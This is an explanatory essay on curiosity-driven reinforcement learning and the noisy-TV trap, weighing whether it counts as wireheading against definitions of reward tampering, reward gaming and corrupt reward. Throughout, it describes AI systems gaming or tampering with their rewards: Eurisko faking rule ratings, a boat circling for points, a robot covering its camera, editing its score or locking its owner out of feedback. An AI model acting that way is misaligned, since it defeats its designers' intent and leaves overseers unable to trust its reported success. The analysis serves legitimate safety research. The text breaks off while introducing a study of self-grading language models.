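# Curiosity traps and wireheading: how far the comparison with reward tampering holds

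## The noisy TV and how curiosity rewards work

In a curiosity trap, an artificial agent keeps earning reward for curiosity after it has stopped learning. The standard example is the noisy TV, a screen in the agent's surroundings that shows random pictures. The agent earns reward whenever it fails to predict what comes next, and it can never predict random pictures, so it can keep watching indefinitely. This looks much like wireheading, a failure described in AI safety research in which an agent stimulates its reward directly instead of doing what its designer meant the reward to encourage. Whether the agent watching the TV is wireheading depends largely on how curiosity rewards work.

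### Agents, rewards and the case for curiosity

Both ideas come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called its environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

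Reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, so the policy has to aim at a total over time. Most systems discount that total. A reward k steps in the future counts for γ^k of its face value, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The policy then maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps a little over a third of its value. A reward of c at every step forever adds up to c/(1 − γ), or 100c here. Discounting therefore keeps the total from an endless stream of reward finite, but a small reward repeated forever can still be worth more than a large temporary one.

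Extrinsic reward is reward for the task itself, such as reaching a goal in a maze. Agents learn well from it when it comes often, but in many tasks it hardly comes at all. The first reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is for getting a key, which requires following a precise path along ladders and ropes and jumping over a skull. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, a philosophy lecture on curiosity, cites an estimate that random play gets the key about once in 500,000 attempts. Until that happens, every policy scores zero, so the scores provide no basis for choosing between policies. Designers can write extra rewards for the intermediate steps by hand, but this is slow and they have to repeat it for each new task.

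Intrinsic reward is the usual way round the problem. The agent's own learning machinery computes it, normally to make the agent explore, and it is available at every step whether or not the task has paid anything. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the combined reward as

r = rᵉ + βrⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic part, rⁱ the intrinsic part, and β a number with which the designer sets how much curiosity counts. In this plain form the learning algorithm sees only the sum. A point earned through curiosity and a point earned through the task have the same effect on the policy.

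### The surprise reward

A curious agent contains a predictor, a learned model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The predictor trains on the agent's experience, so it tends to be accurate in places the agent has visited often and inaccurate elsewhere. A large error is therefore a rough sign of unfamiliar territory, and the simplest curiosity method uses that error as the reward.

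Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, give the standard form:

r = −log p(x′ | x, a)

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, x′ is the next observation, and p is the probability the predictor gave x′ before it arrived. This reward, called the surprise reward, is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the predictor was certain that x′ would follow, the reward is zero. If it gave x′ a probability of one half, the reward is 1 bit, and if it gave x′ a probability of 1 in 1,024, the reward is 10 bits.

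Assigning a probability to every possible image is impractical, so Burda and colleagues used a simpler version in their experiments. The predictor produces a single forecast, f(x, a), and the reward is the squared distance between the forecast and the observation:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

The function φ condenses the image into a shorter list of numbers, its features. The two formulas agree if the predictor's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width centred on f(x, a), because minus the log of the probability density is then the squared distance, multiplied by one constant and shifted by another.

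The reward makes two learning processes work against each other. The policy learns to take the agent where the predictor is wrong, and the predictor learns from what the agent finds there. As the predictor's errors shrink, so does the reward, and the policy starts to take the agent elsewhere. As long as the errors do shrink, the agent explores its environment without anyone telling it where to go.

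This works well in many video games. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and looked at the game score only afterwards. One version beat random play in about three quarters of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a longer run of hits leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. Losing all lives resets the wall to a pattern the agent has seen many times. The curious agent therefore kept the ball in play and scored points as a by-product. In a few games it did worse than random play, because the events that were hard to predict had little to do with earning points.

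### What a perfect predictor still earns

The scheme assumes that errors fall with experience, but some never do. Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data removes it. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty remains however much data is collected. For example, an observer who has watched a million tosses of a fair coin knows a great deal about the coin but still cannot predict the next toss.

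*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the difference with pairs of handwritten digits. A network received the first image of each pair and had to predict the second. If the first image was a 0, the second was identical. If it was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. A predictor trained on squared error soon learned the 0 pairs, but its error on the 1 pairs stayed high. A curiosity reward based on that error would therefore have kept rewarding the random digits long after it stopped rewarding the zeros.

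For the surprise reward the size of the leftover payment has an exact expression. Write q for the true probabilities of the next observation and p for the predictor's. The average reward per step is then

H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. Learning shrinks it, and it reaches zero when the predictor is perfect. The first term is the entropy of the observation, which measures how random the observation is, and learning does not change it. So an agent with a perfect predictor still earns an average reward of H(q) per step for as long as it stays.

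Suppose a TV jumps at each step to one of four channels, all equally likely, and the predictor initially assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its surprise is then 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits for the respective channels, an average of 2.25 bits. As it learns the true odds, the average falls to 2 bits and stays there. The lost 0.25 bits came from the predictor's ignorance of the odds, and the remaining 2 bits come from the TV's randomness.

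The squared-error version has a similar floor, at the variance of the noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which proposes a better curiosity reward, uses a test world where the floor is easy to calculate. The world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and in half of them every visit produces a new pattern of 200 binary pixels, each set by a fair coin toss. The best forecast for each of these pixels is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. Over 200 pixels, the distance between forecast and observation is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, and training cannot bring it below that.

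Now give the agent an alternative to the four-channel TV. A new corridor opens off the room, and its surprise starts at 5 bits and halves at each step as the predictor learns what is in it. The corridor is where the learning is, and at first it pays two and a half times as much as the TV. Over the long run the comparison looks different. At a discount factor of 0.99 the TV is worth 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 bits. The corridor is worth 5/(1 − 0.99 × 0.5), about 9.9 bits. How far ahead the agent looks decides which is better:

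| Discount factor | TV, watched for ever | Corridor, explored for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 bits | 6.7 bits |
| 0.75 | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| 0.9 | 20 bits | 9.1 bits |
| 0.99 | 200 bits | 9.9 bits |

Short-sighted agents, those with a discount factor below 0.75, prefer the corridor, and agents with a higher factor prefer the TV. Designers usually choose factors well above 0.75, because an agent needs a long view to reach distant goals. If the agent can switch freely between the two, its best plan at 0.99 is to spend two steps in the corridor, collecting 5 bits and then 2.5, and to return to the TV for good once the corridor's next reward drops to 1.25. That plan is worth about 203.5 bits, 3.5 more than watching the TV from the start.

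Nagel is more hopeful, and expects an agent rewarded for surprise to learn to pass up small surprises, such as coin flips, for actions that could bring larger ones in the long run. The arithmetic supports her when the larger surprises keep coming. An agent that always had a new corridor to enter would never go back to the TV, since the first step in each corridor gives 5 bits. But any finite world eventually runs out of new corridors, and a single coin tossed at every step gives a total of 100 bits at a discount factor of 0.99, ten times the total from the corridor.

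The task can lose out to the TV in the same way. Suppose that reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and that surprise is weighted by β. Watching the TV is then worth 200β, which is more than a goal within immediate reach whenever β is above 0.005. For a more distant goal, the threshold is lower.

The same problem can arise without true randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that it can also come from a poor learning algorithm, a predictor too simple for its subject, or a view of only part of the environment. A small network would predict a screen driven by a deterministic but complicated program no better than it predicts pure noise. How long such a screen keeps generating reward depends on the predictor as much as on the screen.

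### The television in the maze

By 2018 the noisy TV was a familiar thought experiment. Burda and colleagues at OpenAI, Berkeley and Edinburgh had not seen the effect in their game experiments, so they built an environment to produce it.

The researchers began with a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and zero otherwise. Agents with only this extrinsic reward did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which changed the channel at random.

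The experiment used two kinds of features, or choices of φ. Random features come from an untrained neural network with fixed weights. Inverse dynamics features come from a network trained to infer, from two successive observations, which action the agent took in between. Inverse dynamics features ought to discard whatever the agent cannot influence, so they might well leave out a TV that flickered by itself. But when the agent has a remote control, a new picture on the screen is good evidence that it changed the channel, so encoding the picture helps the network identify the action.

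With either kind of feature, the TV drastically slowed learning, but in runs that went on long enough, the agents sometimes came to reach the goal consistently. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz (*Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*) that the agent sometimes got away from the screen, but only when its surroundings seemed more interesting than the next thing on TV. That fits the corridor calculation, in which an agent leaves whenever something else gives more reward. The experiment was small, with curves that average three runs each, and it supports a more modest claim than the thought experiment does: the TV is a strong attraction, but a real agent in training can sometimes escape it.

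Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found a more complete trap in a simpler setting, small grid worlds of four and six rooms. One action did nothing except fill about half of the next observation with random numbers. Agents with a squared-error curiosity reward explored the rooms well without this noise source, but hardly explored them with it.

The effect also turned out to occur in some ordinary games. Later in 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tested a prediction-error agent on a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. By the end of training, the agent was moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, the agent's predictor could not determine whether the next step would carry it across, so every crossing earned a curiosity reward. The agent finished with a mean score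 of 400, while the same training algorithm with no curiosity reward reached 2,497. The irreducible noise came from the controls, with no television added to the game. Similar behaviour appeared in two other games, Private Eye and Pitfall!.

### An old problem and an open question

Around 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early form of artificial curiosity in which a learning system receives reward whenever its world model's predictions are wrong. The system would become "bored" with whatever it had learned to predict, and move on. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) identified the trap in this idea. In an environment with random elements, the controller will concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts and keep receiving reward there, even though its model can't be expected to improve. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictor instead of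 error, which was the starting point for many of the later remedies.

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) later described an agent sitting in front of a screen of white noise. The noise carries a great deal of information in Claude Shannon's sense, because each image is improbable, but it contains no regularity for the agent to discover. Schmidhuber compared this agent with one that stays in the dark, where everything is predictable and there is equally little to learn. An agent rewarded for surprise would avoid the dark room but would get the most reward from watching the white noise.

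Researchers have tended to describe the trapped agent as self-indulgent. Google Research's *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* compares its behaviour to procrastination. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes "couch-potato" issues, in which the agent finds a way to "instantly gratify itself" through actions with unpredictable results. Burda and colleagues observed that an agent that is the source of the randomness can "reward itself without making any actual progress".

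These phrases come close to accounts of wireheading. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* uses that word for an agent that intervenes in the supply of its own reward and so separates the reward from what it was supposed to represent. The surprise reward was supposed to represent learning about the world, but in front of the TV the agent keeps receiving it at every step after the learning has stopped. The reward also comes from a predictor inside the agent, and the agent can use the remote control to keep that predictor wrong. Yet the predictor is working correctly and the agent is doing what the formula rewards, so it is unclear whether this counts as wireheading.

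## What counts as wireheading, reward tampering and reward gaming

Researchers use "wireheading" in several senses. The broadest covers any agent that gets more reward without doing more of what the reward was meant to encourage. The narrowest covers only an agent that overwrites the reward value its learning algorithm receives. The agent in front of the noisy TV is wireheading only in the broadest sense.

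### From rats to machines

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the reward-processing areas of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on a small current. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) recounts that the rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and lost interest in food, water, sleep and sex. Food normally reaches a rat's reward system through the senses, so the reward carries some information about whether the rat has eaten. The current bypassed the senses, so the reward no longer depended on anything the rat needed to stay alive.

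The experimenters placed the electrode and supplied the lever, and the rats only learned to press it. If this is the model case of wireheading, an agent can wirehead using a shortcut it did not build. The researchers who put a television in a maze likewise supplied the remote control.

Yampolskiy found very few machine examples, and both of the historical ones came from one program. Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields while revising its own rules. Some nights it changed its standards so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing until morning. On another occasion, a rule appeared that only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which soon gave it a very high rating. Eurisko had changed the standard of success in the first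 case, but only falsified the records in the second. Lenat solved the problem by moving the code that judged success out of Eurisko's reach.

Yampolskiy defines wireheading as triggering a reward system directly, and a looser version of the definition includes counterfeiters and students who cheat in exams. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses the word only for agents that tamper with the physical implementation of their reward, such as a board-game program that interferes with the sensor counting its score. Both the broad and narrow uses are still current, sometimes within one paper. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) first describes wireheading as raising the reward signal without a matching improvement at the task. A few lines later it restricts the term to interference with how the reward is computed or observed.

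### A cleaning robot with three short cuts

Suppose a robot's owner wants a clean room, and ten pieces of dirt lie on the floor. A program counts the pieces of dirt in the robot's camera image, and at each step the robot receives a reward of 10 minus the count. The reward starts at 0 and rises to 10 if the robot cleans the whole room.

The robot can also get the reward in three ways that leave all ten pieces of dirt in the room. It can push the dirt under the rug, where the camera does not see it, for a reward of 10. It can cover the lens with a picture of a clean floor, which also gives 10. Or it can overwrite its score in memory with 1,000.

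### The self-delusion function

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea into a formal model. A principal, the person or program the agent works for, observes the state of the world s and gives out an inner reward r* = u(s), where u is the principal's true utility function. The agent never sees r*. It receives the observed reward

r = d(r*)

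where d, the self-delusion function, depends on the state. In a normal state d leaves the reward unchanged, so that r = r*. If the agent has altered its sensor to report 1 whatever happens, then d(r*) = 1 for every r*.

Their example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If it expects to win 90% of its games, its expected reward from honest play is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A sensor that always reports a win would give it 1, so even a very strong player gains by altering its sensor, provided it expects the alteration to work. An agent that ranked outcomes by u instead of r would gain nothing from the alteration, because its position on the board would be no better. Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people offered the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which supplies pleasant illusions in place of real life. The reward maximiser would enter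 the machine and the utility maximiser would refuse.

The model also assumes that the observed reward equals the inner reward unless the agent deliberately chooses an action that deludes it. It leaves out broken sensors and bad luck, so any gap between r and r* results from the agent's own choice.

For the cleaning robot, true utility is 10 minus the number of pieces of dirt in the room, wherever they are. Covering the camera turns an inner reward of 0 into an observed reward of 10, and editing the score turns it into 1,000. Both are self-delusion. Sweeping dirt under the rug is harder to classify. The formula alone would count it as delusion, because the inner reward is 0 and the robot receives 10. But Everitt and Hutter introduced d to represent sensors and signals that the agent has subverted, and hiding dirt subverts neither. The reward is wrong because the program counts visible dirt,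 while the owner cares about all dirt. The 2016 model doesn't represent that mistake separately, because it assumes that the principal judges the state correctly.

### Reward tampering and reward gaming

In a later paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) divide reward hacking, the general name for getting reward without doing the task, into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward. In reward tampering, it changes the process. A tampering agent changes the objective to match the world as it already is, rather than acting on the world to meet the objective as an agent normally would. Everitt and Hutter explicitly exclude gaming from tampering because a gaming agent does not change the objective.

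They divide tampering into three kinds, according to which part of the reward process the agent interferes with.

Reward function tampering changes the rule that turns states into reward. Everitt and Hutter illustrate it with a small grid world in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The reward is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

with a = 1 and b = −1 at the start, which is what the user wants. Two tiles on the grid flip the signs of a and b when the agent stands on them. With one diamond and three rocks in the goal area the reward is 1 − 3 = −2. If the agent first flips b to +1, the same arrangement pays 4, though the user likes it no better than before. They also place Olds and Milner's rats under this heading, along with an imagined system-administration program that discovers a variable in memory that controls its reward and raises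 it.

Feedback tampering arises when people's ratings train the reward function. The agent may stop the user from giving ratings, or manipulate the user into giving favourable ones. User ratings are still a promising defence against reward gaming, because the user can mark down any trick as soon as it appears.

Input tampering feeds false information to an intact reward function. An agent might glue a picture in front of its camera, or a self-driving car might use a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Everitt and Hutter define input tampering as changing the relationship between the reward function's input and the relevant facts *beyond its intended range of variation*. The last phrase excludes changes the designer expected, such as the change in a robot's camera view when it turns its head.

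To count as tampering, the change must also come from the agent. If the user rewrites the reward function, that is a correction, and if a power surge rewrites it, that is an accident.

Under these definitions, a robot that edits its score tampers with its reward function, and one that covers its camera tampers with the input. If the owner rated the room every evening and the program learned from the ratings, a robot that locked the owner out at rating time would be tampering with feedback. The robot that hides dirt under the rug is gaming, because it exploits a flaw in a program that counts only visible dirt.

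The line between the rug and the camera cover is not sharp. Both put something between the lens and the dirt, and a cloth moved gradually from the lens to the floor could block the same view at every point. Where tampering stops and gaming begins depends on which arrangements of the room the designer expected the camera to handle. A later revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper describes input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which a false input causes the reward function to give the wrong reward. The revision also leaves goals that arise from "intrinsic objectives" for future work, so applying the framework to curiosity goes beyond the cases it analyses.

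### Corrupt reward from any cause

Two years before they were separating tampering from gaming, Everitt and Hutter had worked with others on a framework that treats the two together. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave each state s a true reward R*(s) and a corruption function C, which varies from state to state. The agent observes

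R(s) = C(R*(s))

This has the same form as the self-delusion equation, but it assumes nothing about the cause. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In another, an intelligent agent hijacks its reward channel. A third is a real program trained on a boat-racing game, which scored highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets while losing every race. The game's scoring worked correctly, but Everitt and colleagues still set the true reward at 0, because the designers wanted the boat to race and it made no progress along the track.

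"True reward" here means the reward the designer intended, so any gap between it and the observed reward counts as corruption. All three of the cleaning robot's shortcuts qualify, because each has a true reward of 0 but they have observed rewards of 10, 10 and 1,000. So does a case in which the robot does nothing, the lens fogs up, and the program detects no dirt in the blurred picture.

An agent that sees only its observed reward has little chance of detecting corruption. Everitt and colleagues measured performance by regret, the amount of true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. They proved that if any corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the worst possible value. The robot in the shower has no more reason to suspect its reward there than its reward for baking a cake. *Advanced Artificial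 Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* draws a similar conclusion about an idealised agent that receives a large reward as a sign that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was that the reward was sent, and no observation can prove it wrong.

### Acting on the world or on the measurement

Another way to draw the boundary is to ask what the agent's action changes. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, start from an agent that is completely separate from its environment and can influence only the state of the outside world. Such an agent cannot wirehead. Real agents run on physical machines within their environment, so they may also be able to change their own parts. Majha and colleagues list six possible targets:

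- the reward signal
- the reward function
- the observation signal
- the function that produces observations
- the agent's beliefs
- the procedure that updates those beliefs

An agent is wireheading if it acts on any of these instead of acting only on the state of the world. They conjecture that an agent's goals can otherwise diverge from its designer's only through specification gaming, their term for exploiting flaws in the reward function. They give the boat race as the classic example.

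On this account, covering the camera and editing the score are wireheading, and using the rug is gaming. The two targets that involve beliefs apply to a different kind of robot, whose reward depends on how much dirt it *believes* is in the room. That robot gains nothing by covering its camera, because failing to see dirt is no reason to think the dirt has gone. It could still edit the memory that holds the belief. Curiosity rewards somewhat resemble this case because they also depend on a model inside the agent.

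Majha and colleagues tested four of the six routes in simulated grids, 7 to 20 squares on a side. Each grid contained a special tile that altered the agent's reward signal, reward function, observation signal or observation function when the agent stepped on it. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile and wireheaded, while those with less computing power sometimes missed the opportunity. Because the experimenters put the tile there, the result is evidence about whether a reward maximiser will use an existing opportunity to wirehead, but not about how easily it would create one. They acknowledge that their definition of wireheading includes some harmless behaviour. An agent that improved its own faulty observation function would count as wireheading even if its designer were pleased with the change.

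Some alignment researchers instead distinguish an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. In the easy problem, the designer can write the objective as a function and put it in the agent. The agent has a reason to rewrite this function if it tries to maximise the function's future output, but not if it uses the present function to compare possible futures. In the hard problem, the objective is in a person's mind, and the agent has to learn it from evidence it can influence, such as that person's approval. The easy problem corresponds to reward function tampering, such as a robot editing its score, and the hard problem to feedback tampering, such as a robot persuading its owner to like dust. Input tampering does not fit neatly into either problem.

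In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong (2019) says that an agent wireheads if it manipulates a *narrow* measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal, and the channel then stops measuring the goal. His example is an AI that gets reward for raising the air pressure. It is clearly wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, takes control of the world's barometers, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide may be disastrous, but it is not a clear case of wireheading, because the AI has changed something as large as the thing it was supposed to change. Armstrong accepts that the boundary is vague, since the domes could grow until they merged into one. The robot's camera and score are narrow channels, but moving the dirt under the rug is probably not wireheading, because the robot has to move every piece of dirt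 in the room.

*Clarifying wireheading terminology* gives the strictest definition of wireheading, which covers only direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. It treats tampering with the reward function and tampering with that function's inputs as separate categories. Of the robot's three shortcuts, only editing the score is wireheading in this sense.

### Four tests

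These definitions disagree because they combine a small number of conditions in different ways. Four questions cover most of the differences:

- **Separation.** Has the reward come apart from the intended objective, so that the agent can collect it without bringing about what the designer wanted?
- **Cause.** Do the agent's own actions bring this about, as opposed to an accident or a change by someone else?
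- **Process.** Do those actions change the reward process, meaning the sensors, the reward function or the feedback that trains it?
- **Reading.** Is the reward false, in that it differs from what the original reward function would give if its input were accurate?

Covering the camera and editing the score each meet all four conditions. Hiding the dirt meets only separation and cause, because the robot does not touch the camera or the program, and the reading is accurate. The program counts visible dirt, and there is none. The fogged lens meets separation and reading, but the robot did not cause it. Wiping the lens clean would make the reading accurate again, but it would also be an action on the reward process. A definition based on process alone would therefore include this useful repair.

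### First verdicts on the noisy TV

An agent that has learned the odds of the four-channel TV still earns an average of 2 bits per step. If the designer wanted it to learn about its environment, it is now earning reward without serving that objective. The agent is responsible for this, at least in the sense that it stays in front of the TV and keeps pressing the remote control. The remote changes the picture but not the camera or the reward formula. The reading is also accurate, because each picture does carry 2 bits of surprise. On this first pass, the agent is like the robot that hides dirt under the rug in all these respects.

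| Definition | Hides dirt | Covers camera | Edits score | Watches noisy TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading, loose sense (Yampolskiy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupt reward (Everitt and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow measurement channel (Armstrong) | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Self-delusion, 2016 (Everitt and Hutter) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward tampering, 2019 (Everitt and Hutter) | No, gaming | Yes, input | Yes, reward function | No, gaming |
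| Action on the agent's own parts (Majha and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direct change to the reward signal (*Clarifying wireheading terminology*) | No | No | Yes | No |

The broad definitions include the TV because they require little more than separation. Yampolskiy's list of dangers includes a machine that finds a simple action with an immediate reward and repeats it endlessly, which fairly describes an agent with a remote control. He also counts television among the "delusion boxes" that people use. A delusion box is normally a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard regards it as a natural way to extend wireheading to agents without a reward signal. The stricter definitions exclude the TV because they also require interference with the reward process or a false reading.

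Armstrong's definition is the hardest to apply, and his own examples support opposite conclusions about the agent at the TV. He calls the dome around a barometer clear wireheading, even though the barometer correctly measures the air inside. The agent at the TV could therefore be wireheading even though its measurement is accurate, since it too has found one small place where the measurement is high and no longer tracks what the designer wanted. But Armstrong doubts that the boat in the lagoon was wireheading, partly because the boat was meant to hit targets. The designer of a curiosity reward likewise intended the agent to seek out surprising pictures.

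The narrow verdicts also depend on the assumption that the TV lies outside the reward process. This kind of boundary is fairly easy to draw for the cleaning robot, because the dirt in the room is separate from the program that counts it. But a curious agent's predictor trains on whatever the agent chooses to look at, so the agent's choices affect both the world that the reward measures and the predictor used to measure it.

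## Whether it matters that the agent computes its own reward

The case for calling the agent at the noisy TV a wireheader starts from the predictor inside it, and has four premises:

1. The agent's own predictor computes its reward.
2. The designer meant this reward to track learning about the world.
3. At the TV the reward stays high while the agent learns nothing.
4. An agent is wireheading if it gains reward by a route cut off from what the designer meant the reward to track.

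Curiosity researchers describe their agents in terms that support the argument. Burda and colleagues define intrinsic rewards as those "generated by the agent itself". *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* presents curiosity as a way for the agent to "create rewards for itself", and compares it to an animal's ability to reward itself for novelty through its dopamine system. In one of the paper's experiments, agents had to navigate mazes and could also fire a weapon. An agent with a standard curiosity reward learned to keep firing, which made interesting pictures for it to look at. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, calls the TV an "agent-controlled source of intrinsic reward" and likens it to an action that resets an agent's needs directly.

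A chess program is rewarded only if it wins, which its opponent may prevent, but the curious agent's reward doesn't depend on anyone else. When the agent presses the remote control, its own predictor gets the next picture wrong, and its own code converts the error into reward. The rats that pressed Olds and Milner's lever were in much the same position.

Premise 2 depends on what the designer wanted, and premise 4 depends on what counts as tampering. The other two premises concern only how the reward works. They are true, but they are not enough to establish the argument's conclusion.

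### Inside the agent or outside it

Every reward has to be computed, often by the agent's own hardware. The cleaning robot carries the program that counts dirt, and animals carry their own reward systems. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) discusses the field's usual diagram, in which a "critic" in the environment sends rewards to the agent. In an animal, the critic is part of the nervous system. The "agent" in the diagram is only the component that learns from reward, and its environment includes the rest of the body. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh et al., 2010) redraws the diagram with an internal and an external environment, and all reward comes from the internal one. The reward signals for eating and for seeing something new then both come from the internal environment.

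An agent isn't wireheading just because it computes its own reward. A hungry rat's brain computes the reward it gets from ordinary food, and the rat isn't wireheading when it eats. Moving the computation outside the agent also wouldn't free it from the TV. If engineers put the predictor on a separate computer, which received the same camera feed and sent the agent a number at each step, the agent would get exactly the same rewards and learn the same policy.

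Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, wherever it is located. They always count the computation of reward as external, even when it happens inside the agent's body, because it defines the task. On this view, what matters is how far the agent can set the reward it receives.

The agent at the TV has little control over its reward. The predictor computes the reward, as premise 1 states, but once it has learned the true odds, the average reward depends only on the TV. With eight equally likely channels instead of four, the average would be 3 bits instead of 2. If the TV jammed on one channel, the reward would fall to zero as soon as the predictor had learned this, and pressing the button would not bring it back. An engineer could work out these values from the TV's wiring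 diagram without knowing anything about the agent.

### An accurate reading

Premise 3 needs a small qualification. From each picture, the agent learns which channel the TV has just jumped to, which is 2 bits of information, but nothing further about how the TV behaves. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information as the extra reward that an ideal agent could expect because of what it has observed, compared with what it believed at the start. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value because it leaves a smaller area to search. Watching the TV adds to the agent's record of past observations, but it has no value if those observations cannot help the agent get more reward. In this sense, premise 3 is true.

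The reward is still a correct measurement, because the predictor did fail to foresee the picture. When the cleaning robot covers its camera, an inspector could find the error in its reward by looking at the floor, but checking the curious agent's reward against its predictor and camera would reveal no error.

A defender of the argument could reply that surprise was only a stand-in for learning, and that 2 bits is a false measurement of learning because the right figure is zero. But by that reasoning, every badly chosen reward is a false measurement. The score of the boat circling in the lagoon is also false as a measure of progress around the track. This would erase the distinction between gaming a reward and tampering with it, which is useful to engineers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* notes that gaming calls for a better specified reward, while tampering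 calls for a system whose agent cannot control its reward signal. Protecting the curious agent's camera and code would leave the TV as attractive as before.

### A reward that changes as the agent learns

A surprise reward differs from a reward for reaching a goal more because it depends on the agent's history than because of where its code is located. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) describes an extrinsic reward as coming from a static function that does not depend on the agent's previous experience. The goal in the maze gives a reward of 1 on every visit, but surprise at the same event changes as the predictor learns. In the four-channel example, the reward for the channel to which the predictor first assigned a probability of 1/8 falls from 3 bits to 2, while the reward for the channel it first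 put at 1/2 rises from 1 bit to 2.

The usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Lidayan and colleagues point out that an intrinsic reward can depend on everything the agent has observed, and therefore on the internal state of its learning algorithm. The sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward is therefore not, in general, a valid reward for the original process. Burda and colleagues treated the change in reward as the agent learns as an engineering problem. They divided each reward by a running estimate of how much the agent's discounted totals had varied, so the same amount of surprise could produce a different reward depending on earlier rewards.

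The agent also chooses the data that changes its reward. Its policy determines what it observes, the predictor trains on those observations, and the trained predictor determines the reward for the next one. This resembles feedback tampering. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that discovers it can design the next update to its reward function and uses that update to install a function that always gives the maximum reward.

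A curious agent could in principle do something comparable, because it would earn more reward if its predictor stayed inaccurate. Suppose the predictor is so small that learning one room makes it forget another. An agent that moved back and forth between the rooms could repeatedly earn reward from prediction errors about the same facts, even in a world with no randomness. Its reward would then come from damage that its own behaviour did to the predictor, and the comparison with tampering would be much closer.

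Watching a noisy TV improves the agent's predictor, which slightly lowers its average reward. Once the predictor has learned the odds, further watching changes neither the predictor nor the average reward, and any other predictor that had learned the odds would give the same average. So although the reward depends on the agent's learning, that dependence doesn't keep the agent watching.

### A language model that grades itself

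*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (David Demitri Africa and Hans Ethan Ting) studies an agent that sets its own reward. In its formal model, the world has a hidden state s and the agent sees an observation o. The designer intends the reward to be R\*(s), but the agent receives an implemented reward R̃(o), which lies between 0 and 1. Task-focused actions affect the observation only by changing the state, while a wireheading action affects the observation directly.

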